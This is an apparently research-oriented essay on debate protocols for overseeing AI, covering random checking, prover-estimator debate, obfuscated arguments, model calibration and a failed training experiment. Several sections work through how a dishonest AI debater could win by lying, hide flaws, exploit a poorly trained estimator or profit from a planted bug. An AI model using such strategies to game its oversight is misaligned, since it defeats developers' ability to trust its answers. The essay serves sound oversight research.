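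*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that most real arguments have at least one unstable step. For instance, a debater might begin by spelling out what a vague question means, and a mistake there would ruin everything that follows. The proof by Li and colleagues can allow for a few such steps because it multiplies the chances level by level, so each level could have its own limit. If the top claim needed ten subclaims that must all be true, and the two levels below were 66 to 33 majorities, Bob would catch a lie in at least 1 run in 151. About 690 runs would then be enough, compared with 4,600 if all three levels had a ρ of 10.

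### What an honest Alice needs

An honest Alice defending a true answer wins every run, whatever Bob does, if there is a decomposition that meets three conditions:

- Alice can work out the subclaims of any claim in the tree.
- Alice can correctly answer every claim in the tree.
- The sensitivity is at most ρ at every step, given the correct answers.

The second condition is demanding because, in one run through three levels, Alice has to label 297 subclaims, any of which Bob might draw. She must also be able to answer every claim that a different draw would have led to. Bob doesn't need any of this knowledge, so the protocol avoids the problem that obfuscated arguments create for an honest opponent.

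True-or-false labels also leave Alice no way to express doubt. Suppose an honest Alice gets 1% of leaf labels wrong and makes no other mistakes. Alice would lose about 1% of runs, while a liar might lose only 1.7%. Rejecting the claim after one loss would be unfair, and telling the two rates apart with 99% confidence would take more than 5,000 runs. Majority votes higher in the tree don't help, because Bob follows a single path and the judge sees only the leaf at its end.

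### A guarantee for every question

These worst-case guarantees hold for every question and against any strategy. For prover-estimator debate, in which an AI assigns probabilities to the subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness only on average over the questions, so failures could cluster in one kind of question. For example, a debate could reach the right verdict on 99% of code changes but the wrong one on most changes to password handling, which an attacker would have good reason to target.

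In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob can use the same calculation and random draw against every Alice. The prover-estimator theorem instead describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For each prover strategy, some estimator does well, but different strategies may need different estimators. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which works only once the prover's strategy is fixed. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable, though they report no experiments.

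For Alice, however, honesty is dominant only on questions that meet the completeness conditions. Suppose the limit ρ is 4, 49 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and the judge can assess each paper directly. The honest answer is that there is no majority, but one mistaken label would reverse it, so its sensitivity is 50, which exceeds the limit, and Alice loses at once. If Alice lies and says that 66 papers support the assumption, 17 of those labels are wrong, and Bob has only a 26% chance of drawing one of them. Alice would therefore win 74% of single runs by lying and none by being honest.

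Repeating the debate 16 times cuts the liar's chance of surviving to below 1%, so training could base the reward on many runs instead of one. Training could also let Alice decline a question without a penalty. Even on questions where honesty always wins, single runs give a weak training signal in deep trees, because a liar can win up to 98.3% of runs through three levels.

### Why no checker can do much better

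Li and colleagues also prove that any method that treats the judge as a black box needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. Their proof considers a checker that sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob's help, can talk to Alice, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks m questions, some other set of judge's answers would reverse the conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

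A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both situations must accept the true conclusion at least 1 − 2ε more often than the false one. That requires:

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

For three levels of 66 to 33 majorities and 99% accuracy, the minimum is 58 questions. The protocol uses 268, so a better method could reduce the number of questions by at most a constant factor, here between four and five.

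The circle of 66 papers used to calculate ρ shows why. Suppose an adversary picks one of its 66 runs of 17 papers at random and makes all 17 false. Each paper is in 17 of the runs, so a checker that asks about m papers has at most a 17m/66 chance of finding a false one. With two questions, the chance is at most 52%. Until the checker finds a false paper, every answer looks the same as it would if all 66 labels were right.

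The bound counts both the questions that Bob settles by predicting the judge and those a person answers, so it limits the total work of checking and doesn't rule out a debate with a single human answer. It also applies to one particular decomposition, so Alice may find another for the same claim that takes less work to check. As before, all the leaves have to be different questions.

Under the black-box assumption, the checker can learn nothing about one answer from another. Human judgments are usually more connected. Someone who finds that a laboratory fabricated one paper will doubt its other papers too, and a checker could use such connections to choose better questions. *How to Avoid Debate* gives an extreme example, in which the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial and one question is enough. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a check at a random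 point would almost certainly expose a false set of answers. A database can be recoded in this form, but the method also requires answers at points between the real questions, and a person cannot give those because the in-between questions are meaningless.

Li and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic assumption about human judgment would allow a better protocol. They think it implausible that designers could use the strongest known techniques, because these would require something like reading the code that produces human judgments.

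They also ask whether Bob could do more than draw at random. Bob can presumably solve the same problems as Alice, and might be able to exploit the limits on what she can compute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob challenge Alice with related problems whose answers he has planted. If Alice claims that a large number has no factors in any of several intervals, Bob could multiply two secret primes and ask which interval contains a factor of the result. If Alice cannot answer, she probably didn't know that the original intervals contained no factors. The post reports that the approach works in some cases and fails in others.

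### Random checks without a second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi, who wrote *How to Avoid Debate*, use random checks in a protocol with only one AI. They require the computation to be robust to a fraction ε of wrong answers from the judge. The cheapest version for such computations works as follows:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question for the judge, with its answer. It then sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, after which it cannot feasibly change any entry.
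2. It gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier can check this proof without reading the record.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, each with the same chance, and puts those questions to the judge. One wrong entry is enough to reject the result.

If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the chance that 2/ε random checks find no wrong entry is at most 13.5%, because (1 − ε)^(2/ε) is below 1/e². If fewer are wrong, the result is still correct. About 4.6/ε checks raise the chance of catching a false result to 99%.

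In the tree with three levels of 66 to 33 majorities, at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 leaf answers must be wrong to reverse the conclusion. That is about 0.5% of the leaves, so the verifier needs about 910 checks. Bob skips the subclaims that Alice has already labeled false and so needs only about 270. Over 268 runs, Alice labels about 80,000 subclaims, while the single AI has to record all 970,299 leaf answers. With four levels, these numbers rise to about 410,000 and 96 million.

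The fingerprint protects only against an AI that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an AI with unlimited computing power. In this version, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of questions that depend on earlier answers. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025) that the cryptographic approach requires some restriction on the computation.

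In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only does a calculation and makes a random draw, which an ordinary program could do. Chen and colleagues' objection that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, therefore has little force against this protocol. A second AI is useful mainly for predicting the judge's answers, so that people have to answer fewer questions.

The larger difference is that Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation before the AI starts. They leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe this way, and which realistic tasks are robust enough for their method. Li and colleagues fix only the aggregation rule in advance and let Alice invent the subclaims as the debate proceeds. This suits open-ended work such as a research project, as long as people can tell at each step whether the subclaims would settle the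 claim.

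## Prover-estimator debate: an AI states the probabilities

Random checking requires no probabilities, but it gives the debaters no way to express doubt. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, one AI system, the estimator, has the sole job of expressing doubt. The other, the prover, answers a question and breaks the answer into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.

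The honest debaters that Barnes and Christiano studied could only express a little doubt about every step of an obfuscated argument, which was not enough to win. In prover-estimator debate, a debater can win this way because the prover has to show that the doubt is misplaced.

### The rules

Everyone agrees beforehand on an aggregation rule, the number of levels d and a limit ρ on sensitivity, which must be above 1. The limit also sets the reward ratio, r = 1/ρ. A debate about a yes-or-no question then runs as follows:

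1. The prover answers yes or no.
2. The estimator states a probability p that the right answer is yes. A trusted random number generator draws an answer, which is yes with probability p. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns r^(d+1).
3. The prover says whether p is too high, about right or too low.
4. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
5. The estimator gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
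6. The generator draws one combination from this distribution, and the aggregation rule turns it into an answer to the claim. The prover gains or loses a consistency reward, depending on how that answer compares with p.
7. The prover picks a subclaim to debate next. The new p is the estimator's total probability for all the combinations in which this subclaim is true.
8. Steps 3 to 7 repeat until the debate has gone through d levels. The prover then says once more whether p is too high, about right or too low, and the judge answers the remaining question yes or no.

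The prover's reward at level k is:

r^k × s × (v − p)

Here s is 1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. v is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true, and 0 if it makes the claim false. The level k starts at d and falls by one at each level of the debate. At the bottom, k is 0, so the stake is 1, and v is the judge's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

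The consistency reward stops the estimator from giving a claim a probability that conflicts with its probabilities for the subclaims. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 50%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. A prover that said 50% was too low gains 0.3 × r^k on average.

Before the judge answers, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the facts behind the leaf question. Like cross-examination, this prevents the prover from changing its claims to suit the path the debate has taken.

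In this protocol, the estimator states all the probabilities, rather than the judge or the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting these probabilities from a language model by asking it the same question many times, or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no".

### A debate with three subclaims

Suppose a claim counts as true if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and suppose all three are true. Two subclaims would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 3/2 and r is 2/3. With one level, the stakes are 4/9 for the opening draw, 2/3 for the consistency reward and 1 for the judge's answer. An honest prover answers yes, says every probability is too low, and picks the subclaim that the estimator gives the lowest probability.

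An honest estimator gives the claim and all three subclaims a 100% chance of being true. The prover then earns 4/9, or about 0.44, from the opening draw and nothing afterward, because there are no errors to point out.

The estimator could try to reduce the prover's reward by saying 50%, which halves the opening reward to 0.22. But if it then told the truth about the subclaims, every draw would make the claim true, and the prover would receive 2/3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.33. To avoid this, the estimator needs a joint distribution in which a majority of the subclaims is true only half the time. The distribution that distorts the subclaims' individual probabilities least assigns a 1/2 chance to all three being true and a 1/6 chance to each case where exactly two are false. Each subclaim then has a 2/3 chance of being true.

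This makes the average consistency reward zero, but the prover can now pick any subclaim and say that 2/3 is too low. The judge confirms that the subclaim is true, and the prover earns 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The estimator has lost about 0.56 instead of 0.44, so lying has left it 0.11 worse off.

| What the estimator does | Opening draw | Consistency reward | Judge's answer | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
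| Tells the truth throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Says 50%, then lowers each subclaim to 2/3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Says 50%, then tells the truth about the subclaims | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Says 50%, then treats the subclaims as independent coin flips | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The estimator loses as much by hiding the error as by admitting it, because the stakes grow as fast as the error can shrink. Under this rule, an error of 50 points about the claim can shrink by a factor of 1.5, to 33 points about each subclaim, but the stake then grows by the same factor. In general, if the estimator's opening probability for a true claim is too low by e, and the argument respects the limit ρ, the estimator loses at least (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e by lying. If the stakes were 1 in every round, an honest estimator would lose 1 and a lying one only 0.83, so the estimator would do better by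 lying.

A prover that answers no to the same question earns nothing from an honest estimator, because the opening draw never matches its answer and all the later probabilities are correct.

### Defeating a lie without finding the flaw

Suppose instead that the prover claims a code change works when it doesn't. The change has ten functions, all of which must be right, and one contains a bug that neither AI can locate. The estimator knows from a failed test that something is wrong, so it gives the whole change a 0% chance of working. It then says that exactly one function is broken and that each is equally likely to be the broken one, so each has a 90% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent with the 0% for the whole change.

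If the judge can check a whole function, the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the function is right and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten, the prover has picked the broken function and loses 0.9. The gains and losses cancel out, so the prover earns nothing on average, and saying "too high" does no better.

The prover could split the chosen function into ten steps and hide the bug again. The estimator would then give each step a 1% chance of being wrong, and the prover's bets would still average zero.

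The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters here too. If the estimator says 99.9% for those steps when 99% is right, the prover can say the number is too high. It will then gain 0.999 in one debate out of 100 and lose 0.001 in each of the others, an average gain of 0.009. With ρ = 10 and two levels, an honest prover is guaranteed only 0.001, so the prover would gain nine times as much by lying.

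The protocol therefore has the AI, rather than the human, distinguish between close probabilities. The judge only says whether a step is right, but the estimator can learn from these answers over many debates. It takes about 1,200 independent answers to tell 99% from 99.9% reliably. That is far too many for one debate but reasonable for a training run, provided the estimator can recognize which steps are similar enough to count together.

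### Probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth

The estimator's 90% was wrong for every function, since nine were certainly right and one was certainly broken, but it worked because the prover couldn't do better. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. It examines what it means for a program to assign a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, when each patient's outcome can be observed only once.

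Their answer is a test. Imagine a medical board that receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's probabilities. If the board cannot tell which kind it has, the program's probabilities are as good as the truth for its purposes. A program satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a whole family of examiners if, for every one of them:

|P(examiner says "real", given real outcomes) − P(examiner says "real", given drawn outcomes)| ≤ δ

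In an extreme case, half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation can tell which are which. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes the test.

Dwork and colleagues showed that this test is essentially equivalent to multicalibration when the examiners can also see the probabilities. A multicalibrated program is well calibrated overall and within every group of cases that an examiner can pick out. In a debate, the prover is the examiner, and the groups are the kinds of subclaim it can recognize.

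Suppose a quarter of the functions in a company's code call outside libraries. Those functions are wrong 5% of the time, and the rest 1%. An estimator that gives every function a 2% chance of being wrong is calibrated overall. But a prover that can recognize library calls will say that 2% is too low for those functions and too high for the rest, and will gain from both claims. If the estimator says 5% and 1% instead, the prover can't gain this way until it learns a finer distinction.

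Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists by describing how to build one from the prover. They use online gradient descent, a method that corrects a guess in small steps:

1. Give all 2^q combinations of subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a way in which the prover could use what it knows to gain at least δ on average.
3. Shift the probabilities slightly to make that bet less profitable.
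4. Repeat until no such bet remains.

The number of corrections is at most proportional to 2^q/δ². The finished estimator starts from equal probabilities and applies the corrections in order, querying the prover each time, so it needs little information beyond what the prover has.

Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because finding the profitable bets requires knowing the true answers. It proves only that a fairly small estimator exists, and training would have to find one another way.

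Once the estimator's probabilities pass the test, the prover can gain very little after the opening draw. The prover cannot tell the drawn subclaims from the true ones. The rule turns true subclaims into the true answer to the claim, and the prover could not tell that answer from the estimator's earlier probability either. The prover can therefore gain at most about 2δ from each round.

The debate needs only a form of indistinguishability in which the prover sees the estimator's probabilities for the claims under debate, and this form takes fairly little computation to achieve. Dwork and colleagues showed that the task becomes much harder if examiners can ask the program about any other case or read its code. Under plausible assumptions, the program's size can then no longer be polynomial in the examiners' size and 1/δ.

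### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts:

- **Completeness:** Suppose the prover can correctly answer the question and all its subclaims on a share 1 − γ of questions, and its arguments stay within the sensitivity limit on a share 1 − γ. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
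- **Soundness:** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward over all questions to at most P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Designers can make the slack η as small as they like, but a smaller η requires a larger estimator. Soundness doesn't depend on the sensitivity limit, so it holds even if a dishonest prover offers a very fragile argument.

If the prover is right on 90% of questions, for example, a good estimator limits it to 90% of the full reward plus the slack. The prover could earn more by being right more often. Theorem 6.2 shows that the prover is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions if η is at most a fraction ε of the full reward, neither side can gain more than that by changing its strategy, and the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions. With ε = 1%, the prover is right at least 95% of the time.

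Developers can also use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked. A reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) suggests that the prover is answering correctly, and a much lower one suggests that it is lying or cannot find stable arguments. But this check is reliable only if the estimator is well trained, because a prover can also get a high reward by exploiting a poorly trained one.

### What it costs

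The theorem's estimator has a size of at most:

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²)

Here n is the length of the question, and the size counts basic operations, each of which may include running the prover. The factor q × 2^(3q) grows very quickly with the number of subclaims:

| Subclaims per step, q | q × 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 3 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 11 billion |
| 99 | 2.5 × 10^91 |

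The exponent comes from the 2^q combinations of subclaims. The number of corrections is proportional to 2^q, and each correction involves all 2^q combinations. Writing out the full joint distribution adds another factor of 2^q that the 2025 version did not have.

The theorem therefore does not come close to covering a majority vote over 99 papers. Splitting the papers into small groups does not solve the problem, because a majority of majorities is a different rule. With 81 papers in groups of three over four levels, 16 wrong papers can overturn a unanimous result, compared with 41 in a simple majority vote, so the sensitivity rises from 2 to 5.

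The slack also makes the bound on the estimator's size much larger. If all the subclaims are true in an argument with eight levels of three-way majorities and 3^8 = 6,561 leaves, an honest prover earns 1/1.5^9, or about 0.026. If η is 1% of this, 1/η² is about 15 million. Even with the constant hidden in the O set to 1, the bound is then over a trillion times n, far more than checking all 6,561 leaves would take.

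The bound grows by a factor of about 2.25 per level and the tree by a factor of 3, but with these numbers the tree takes around 90 levels to overtake the bound. The theorem gives an upper limit from one method of proof, and a trained neural network might do as well with much less computation. For arguments of realistic size, though, the proof doesn't guarantee that the estimator will save any work.

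The protocol may still make training easier than choosing subclaims at random. Random choice would give an honest prover an advantage of about 1/q^d over a liar, or 1 in 6,561 in this example, while the new rewards give it about 1 in 38. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that useful signals should appear after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d instead of q^d. That estimate may be too low, because if the rewards vary by chance much more than the size of this advantage, the number of debates needed grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), which is on the order of 1,500 here.

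The correction made this gap much larger. In the 2025 version, the stakes had to grow at least fourfold every round, and 80-fold to tolerate errors of up to 10 percentage points. With eight levels, an honest prover would have been guaranteed less than 10^−17.

### True arguments that earn too little

An honest prover can lose most of its reward if its argument is too sensitive. Suppose the code change works, so all ten functions and all ten steps in each are right, but the debate uses the limit of ρ = 1.5 from the example with three subclaims. With two levels, an honest estimator would concede (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

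The estimator does better by giving the change a 0% chance of working. It claims that exactly one function is broken and gives each function a 90% chance of being right. When the prover picks a function, the estimator spreads the 10% doubt over that function's ten steps, giving each step a 99% chance of being right. These probabilities are all consistent, and the prover can gain only 0.01, when the judge confirms that a step is right.

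These are the numbers an honest estimator would give for a broken change with one hidden bug. The prover earns an average of 0.01 from the sound argument and nothing from the obfuscated one, so telling the two arguments apart again requires accuracy of about one percentage point at every leaf. Raising the limit to ρ = 10 would remove the estimator's reason to deny a true claim, but would also reduce the honest prover's guaranteed reward to 0.001.

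In their summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If a true argument is too fragile, developers may fail to get a correct answer, but a false argument still doesn't benefit the AI making it. That is a reasonable defense of a training method if developers can accept leaving some questions unanswered. It is less reassuring if most important questions have only fragile arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving do not claim to know how common such questions are.

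The paper left open whether a better protocol could do without stability. Li and colleagues have since answered part of this question by proving that the work of checking must grow in proportion to ρ^d when the judge is a black box.

### An average over questions

The soundness guarantee covers the prover's average reward over the questions in training. Suppose the slack is 0.001 and one question in 10,000 concerns a rare type of encryption. The estimator could be so wrong about this type that the prover earns a reward of 1 for every lie about it. This would raise the prover's average by only 0.0001, well within the slack. The guarantee also does not cover questions that differ from those in training.

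Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge cannot always tell which side is right in a single debate. They defend the weaker aim of rewards that push both AI systems toward correct answers. They also said they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but that now looks too pessimistic, since Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, proved a worst-case guarantee for random checking on the same class of problems.

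Random checking therefore has the stronger theory, but prover-estimator debate handles small doubts better. If an honest prover in the random-checking protocol mislabels 1% of leaves, it loses about 1% of debates, which can be hard to distinguish from a dishonest prover's losses. An estimator can give such leaves a 99% chance of being true, and the prover then loses nothing on average from its occasional mistakes. But the completeness theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly.

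### An estimator that has to keep up

The guarantee of correct answers applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover leads and the estimator follows. The prover picks the strategy that earns it the most when the estimator gives its best reply. In an α-approximate equilibrium, each player's choice earns within α of what its best choice would earn.

The order matters because each estimator fits a particular prover, whereas the prover has one honest strategy that works against every estimator. For example, if a prover starts hiding its bugs in configuration files, an estimator that still gives those files a 99.9% chance of being right will lose until it learns to lower that probability.

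Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. The prover would then train mostly against an estimator that had already adapted to it, and would have little time to benefit from a new trick. They also recommend that one AI propose and defend a solution while the other judges how plausible the evidence is, instead of the symmetrical roles that most debate experiments have used.

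In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in the two roles and found that this equilibrium did not emerge.

### When the prover knows more than the estimator

A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. This could easily happen if the prover planted the flaw. Suppose one of ten functions is flawed, and the estimator again gives each a 90% chance of being correct. The prover can pick a function it knows is correct, say 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. By comparison, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 0.01 with one level and ρ = 10.

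Irving replied that the theory assumes both AI systems have the same knowledge and heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Letting the estimator read the prover's reasoning or context should help prevent such secrets. Irving accepted that the protocol would fail if the prover were a much stronger or very different model. The objection in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires equally able AI systems therefore applies to this protocol, although it is a weak objection to random checking.

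Even if the prover and estimator are identical models, the estimator may lack knowledge that the prover has. A prover that wrote the code made many decisions that leave no trace in the finished change, and a copy that sees only the result may be unable to reconstruct them. The theory allows the estimator to consult the prover any number of times, but developers would have to make sure that these consultations gave it the relevant knowledge.

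### The reception

In a comment on the post, Barnes called the formal work a big accomplishment but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. Barnes also objected that the 2025 version excluded arguments in which errors accumulate, and thought the paper's title was a bit misleading.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Alternatively, a protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. For example, mathematicians can quickly recognize a false step in the proof behind a primality test, but nobody knows which interval contains a factor of a large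 number. Prover-estimator debate does not use this difference to help a long honest argument succeed, because its completeness guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is.

Irving agreed with the comment and thought the next steps were more experiments with people and data sets designed to contain obfuscated arguments, because later studies of debate had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted those experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate reaches the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies only test whether debate beats a baseline, and that test requires many cheap, shallow debates.

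Pfau asked whether Barnes's doubts came from already seeing obfuscation as a problem for honest debaters, or from the resources the estimator needs. Barnes replied that the 2020 post had always been about recognizing honest arguments, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the post's original examples.

The calculation for the 100-step code change supports Barnes's view, even under the 2026 rules. An honest prover's reward is so close to a liar's that small errors by the estimator could hide the difference. But Pfau had reason to consider the result significant, because in 2020 a debater could win with an obfuscated argument, and a proof now shows that a well-matched estimator can prevent debaters from gaining from such arguments on average.

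## Experiments with language models as provers and estimators

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator that can distinguish a 1% chance of error in a step from a 0.1% chance, which few people can do reliably. Whether a language model can do it depends on how one gets a probability from it and whether training can make that probability accurate.

### Three ways to get a probability from a model

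The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. Models then tend to give high, round figures, much as people do. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100% and were multiples of 5. When a model lists several possible answers with a confidence for each, the confidences often add up to more than 100%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. An estimator like that would give the same number to almost every step in both good and bad code changes.

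Asking a model to express its confidence in words instead of numbers may reduce overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to rate its confidence with a number, but in only 14% when it could answer in words.

A second way is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, it might write next. A researcher can ask the model whether a step is right and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". This avoids rounding, so the result can be 99.9% or 99.99%, but it may still be wrong. In the experiment with numerical ratings, most of the token probability also fell on the rating for "certain", even in uncertain cases.

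Researchers often correct token probabilities by temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no question, this divides the log-odds by a constant T, fitted on questions with known answers. This is the same correction as dividing a person's stated log-odds by γ and carries the same risk. With T = 1.5, a raw probability of 99.9% becomes 99.0%, so a modest change in T can determine whether the code change looks sound.

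*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares temperature-scaled confidence with stated confidence in four models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 to 11 percentage points for scaled confidence and 16 to 27 points for stated confidence. Even a 3-point gap is more than three times the difference between 99% and 99.9%, although an average over the whole scale is weak evidence about errors near the top. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2023 finding that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than unscaled token probabilities.

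The third way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Small doubts may not show up in a few samples. A model that answers yes 99% of the time will give eight yeses out of eight in 92% of cases, and one that answers yes 99.9% of the time will do so in 99% of cases. Telling the two apart takes about 1,200 answers, which are much easier to get from a model than from people. Counting answers will still make a model look certain if it makes the same mistake every time.

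Token probabilities therefore seem the most practical way to make fine distinctions, if someone can check them against enough known answers. There is little evidence so far on whether any of the three methods can separate 99% from 99.9%.

### How well recent models judge their own chances

Some recent models give good probability estimates on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

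A harder test gave a much worse result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them all. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

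| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities were far too high, but about 71% of the time it gave a higher probability to a problem it solved than to one it failed to solve, where guessing would give 50%. As with people, a model's ranking can be useful even when its probabilities are inaccurate.

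The design probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that lists only the problems it expects to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. But an estimator faces the same kind of selection, since the prover chooses which of the estimator's probabilities to dispute.

The result has limited bearing on subclaims, since judging whether a step is right differs from predicting whether one can prove an open conjecture. It also can't show whether forecasts near certainty are well calibrated, because only one forecast was 90% or higher.

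### Two debaters who both expect to win

Arguing for a side can distort a model's confidence further. In a 2025 experiment, language models debated each other and stated their chance of winning as the debate went on. Their average confidence rose to 83% by the final round, even though a debater that hears good counterarguments should sometimes become less confident. In 61.7% of debates, both sides at some point gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

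Exactly one side wins each debate, so the debaters' stated chances of winning should average 50%. An average of 83% is 33 points too high, no matter which side wins each debate. Two well-calibrated debaters with different information could occasionally both say 75%, but they would both have to be pessimistic in other debates to compensate. That cannot happen if both are confident in most debates.

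The models did no better when they argued against copies of themselves, where neither side had an advantage in ability. Their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

The models' overconfidence in the 2025 experiment is a reason to be wary of the 2018 suggestion that debaters attach a confidence to each of their own points. Prover-estimator debate avoids part of the problem because the estimator does not defend an answer and loses reward when its probabilities are wrong. The models in the experiment had no such training, so their overconfidence doesn't show how a trained estimator would behave.

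### Training a prover and an estimator together

Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first to train language models end to end in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the prover broke that claim into subclaims.

The prover and the estimator both started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and were then trained separately. At the end of each debate, larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) replaced the human judge. They checked the final subclaim several times, and the majority answer was used.

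Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. In every round, the researchers adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score on subclaims that the judge had labeled. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only every fifth round, following the theory's recommendation to update the estimator more often. They rewarded the prover for choosing subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for decompositions that led to correct final answers, and penalized it for moving too far from the original model.

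For comparison, Guan and Hou first ran debates on 300 questions without any training. The estimator's Brier score varied widely between sets of debates. In a few sets, the estimator failed to give a valid probability, which made its score look perfect.

Training had little effect. The Brier score had fewer extreme spikes early on but never improved steadily, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although the larger one trained for four days.

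The decompositions were also poor. In Guan and Hou's published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not properly represent the original claim, and the next was not directly related to the first. The estimator gave a probability near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage.

An estimator that always outputs 50% offers no protection against lies under the protocol's scoring. A prover that knows whether the last subclaim is true can gain 0.5 every time by calling the estimate too low or too high, even if its original answer was wrong. With two levels and ρ = 1.5, an honest prover is guaranteed only 0.30. The results show that the prover barely learned anything, although the abstract reports that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

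### What the failure says about the protocol

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game can reward honest play at its equilibrium while ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. In their account, each weakness made the others worse. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts unreliable, so the estimator trained on poor data. The estimator's errors then had no pattern that the prover could learn to exploit.

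They call this problem structural and say it does not come merely from using small models. Their evidence cannot establish that, because all the models were small and had trouble with the task itself. An estimator that is right about 60% of the time with the passage available may simply not understand it. Guan and Hou also list the models' size, the shallow debates and the lack of direct training in good decomposition as likely causes, and they do not think the result refutes the theory.

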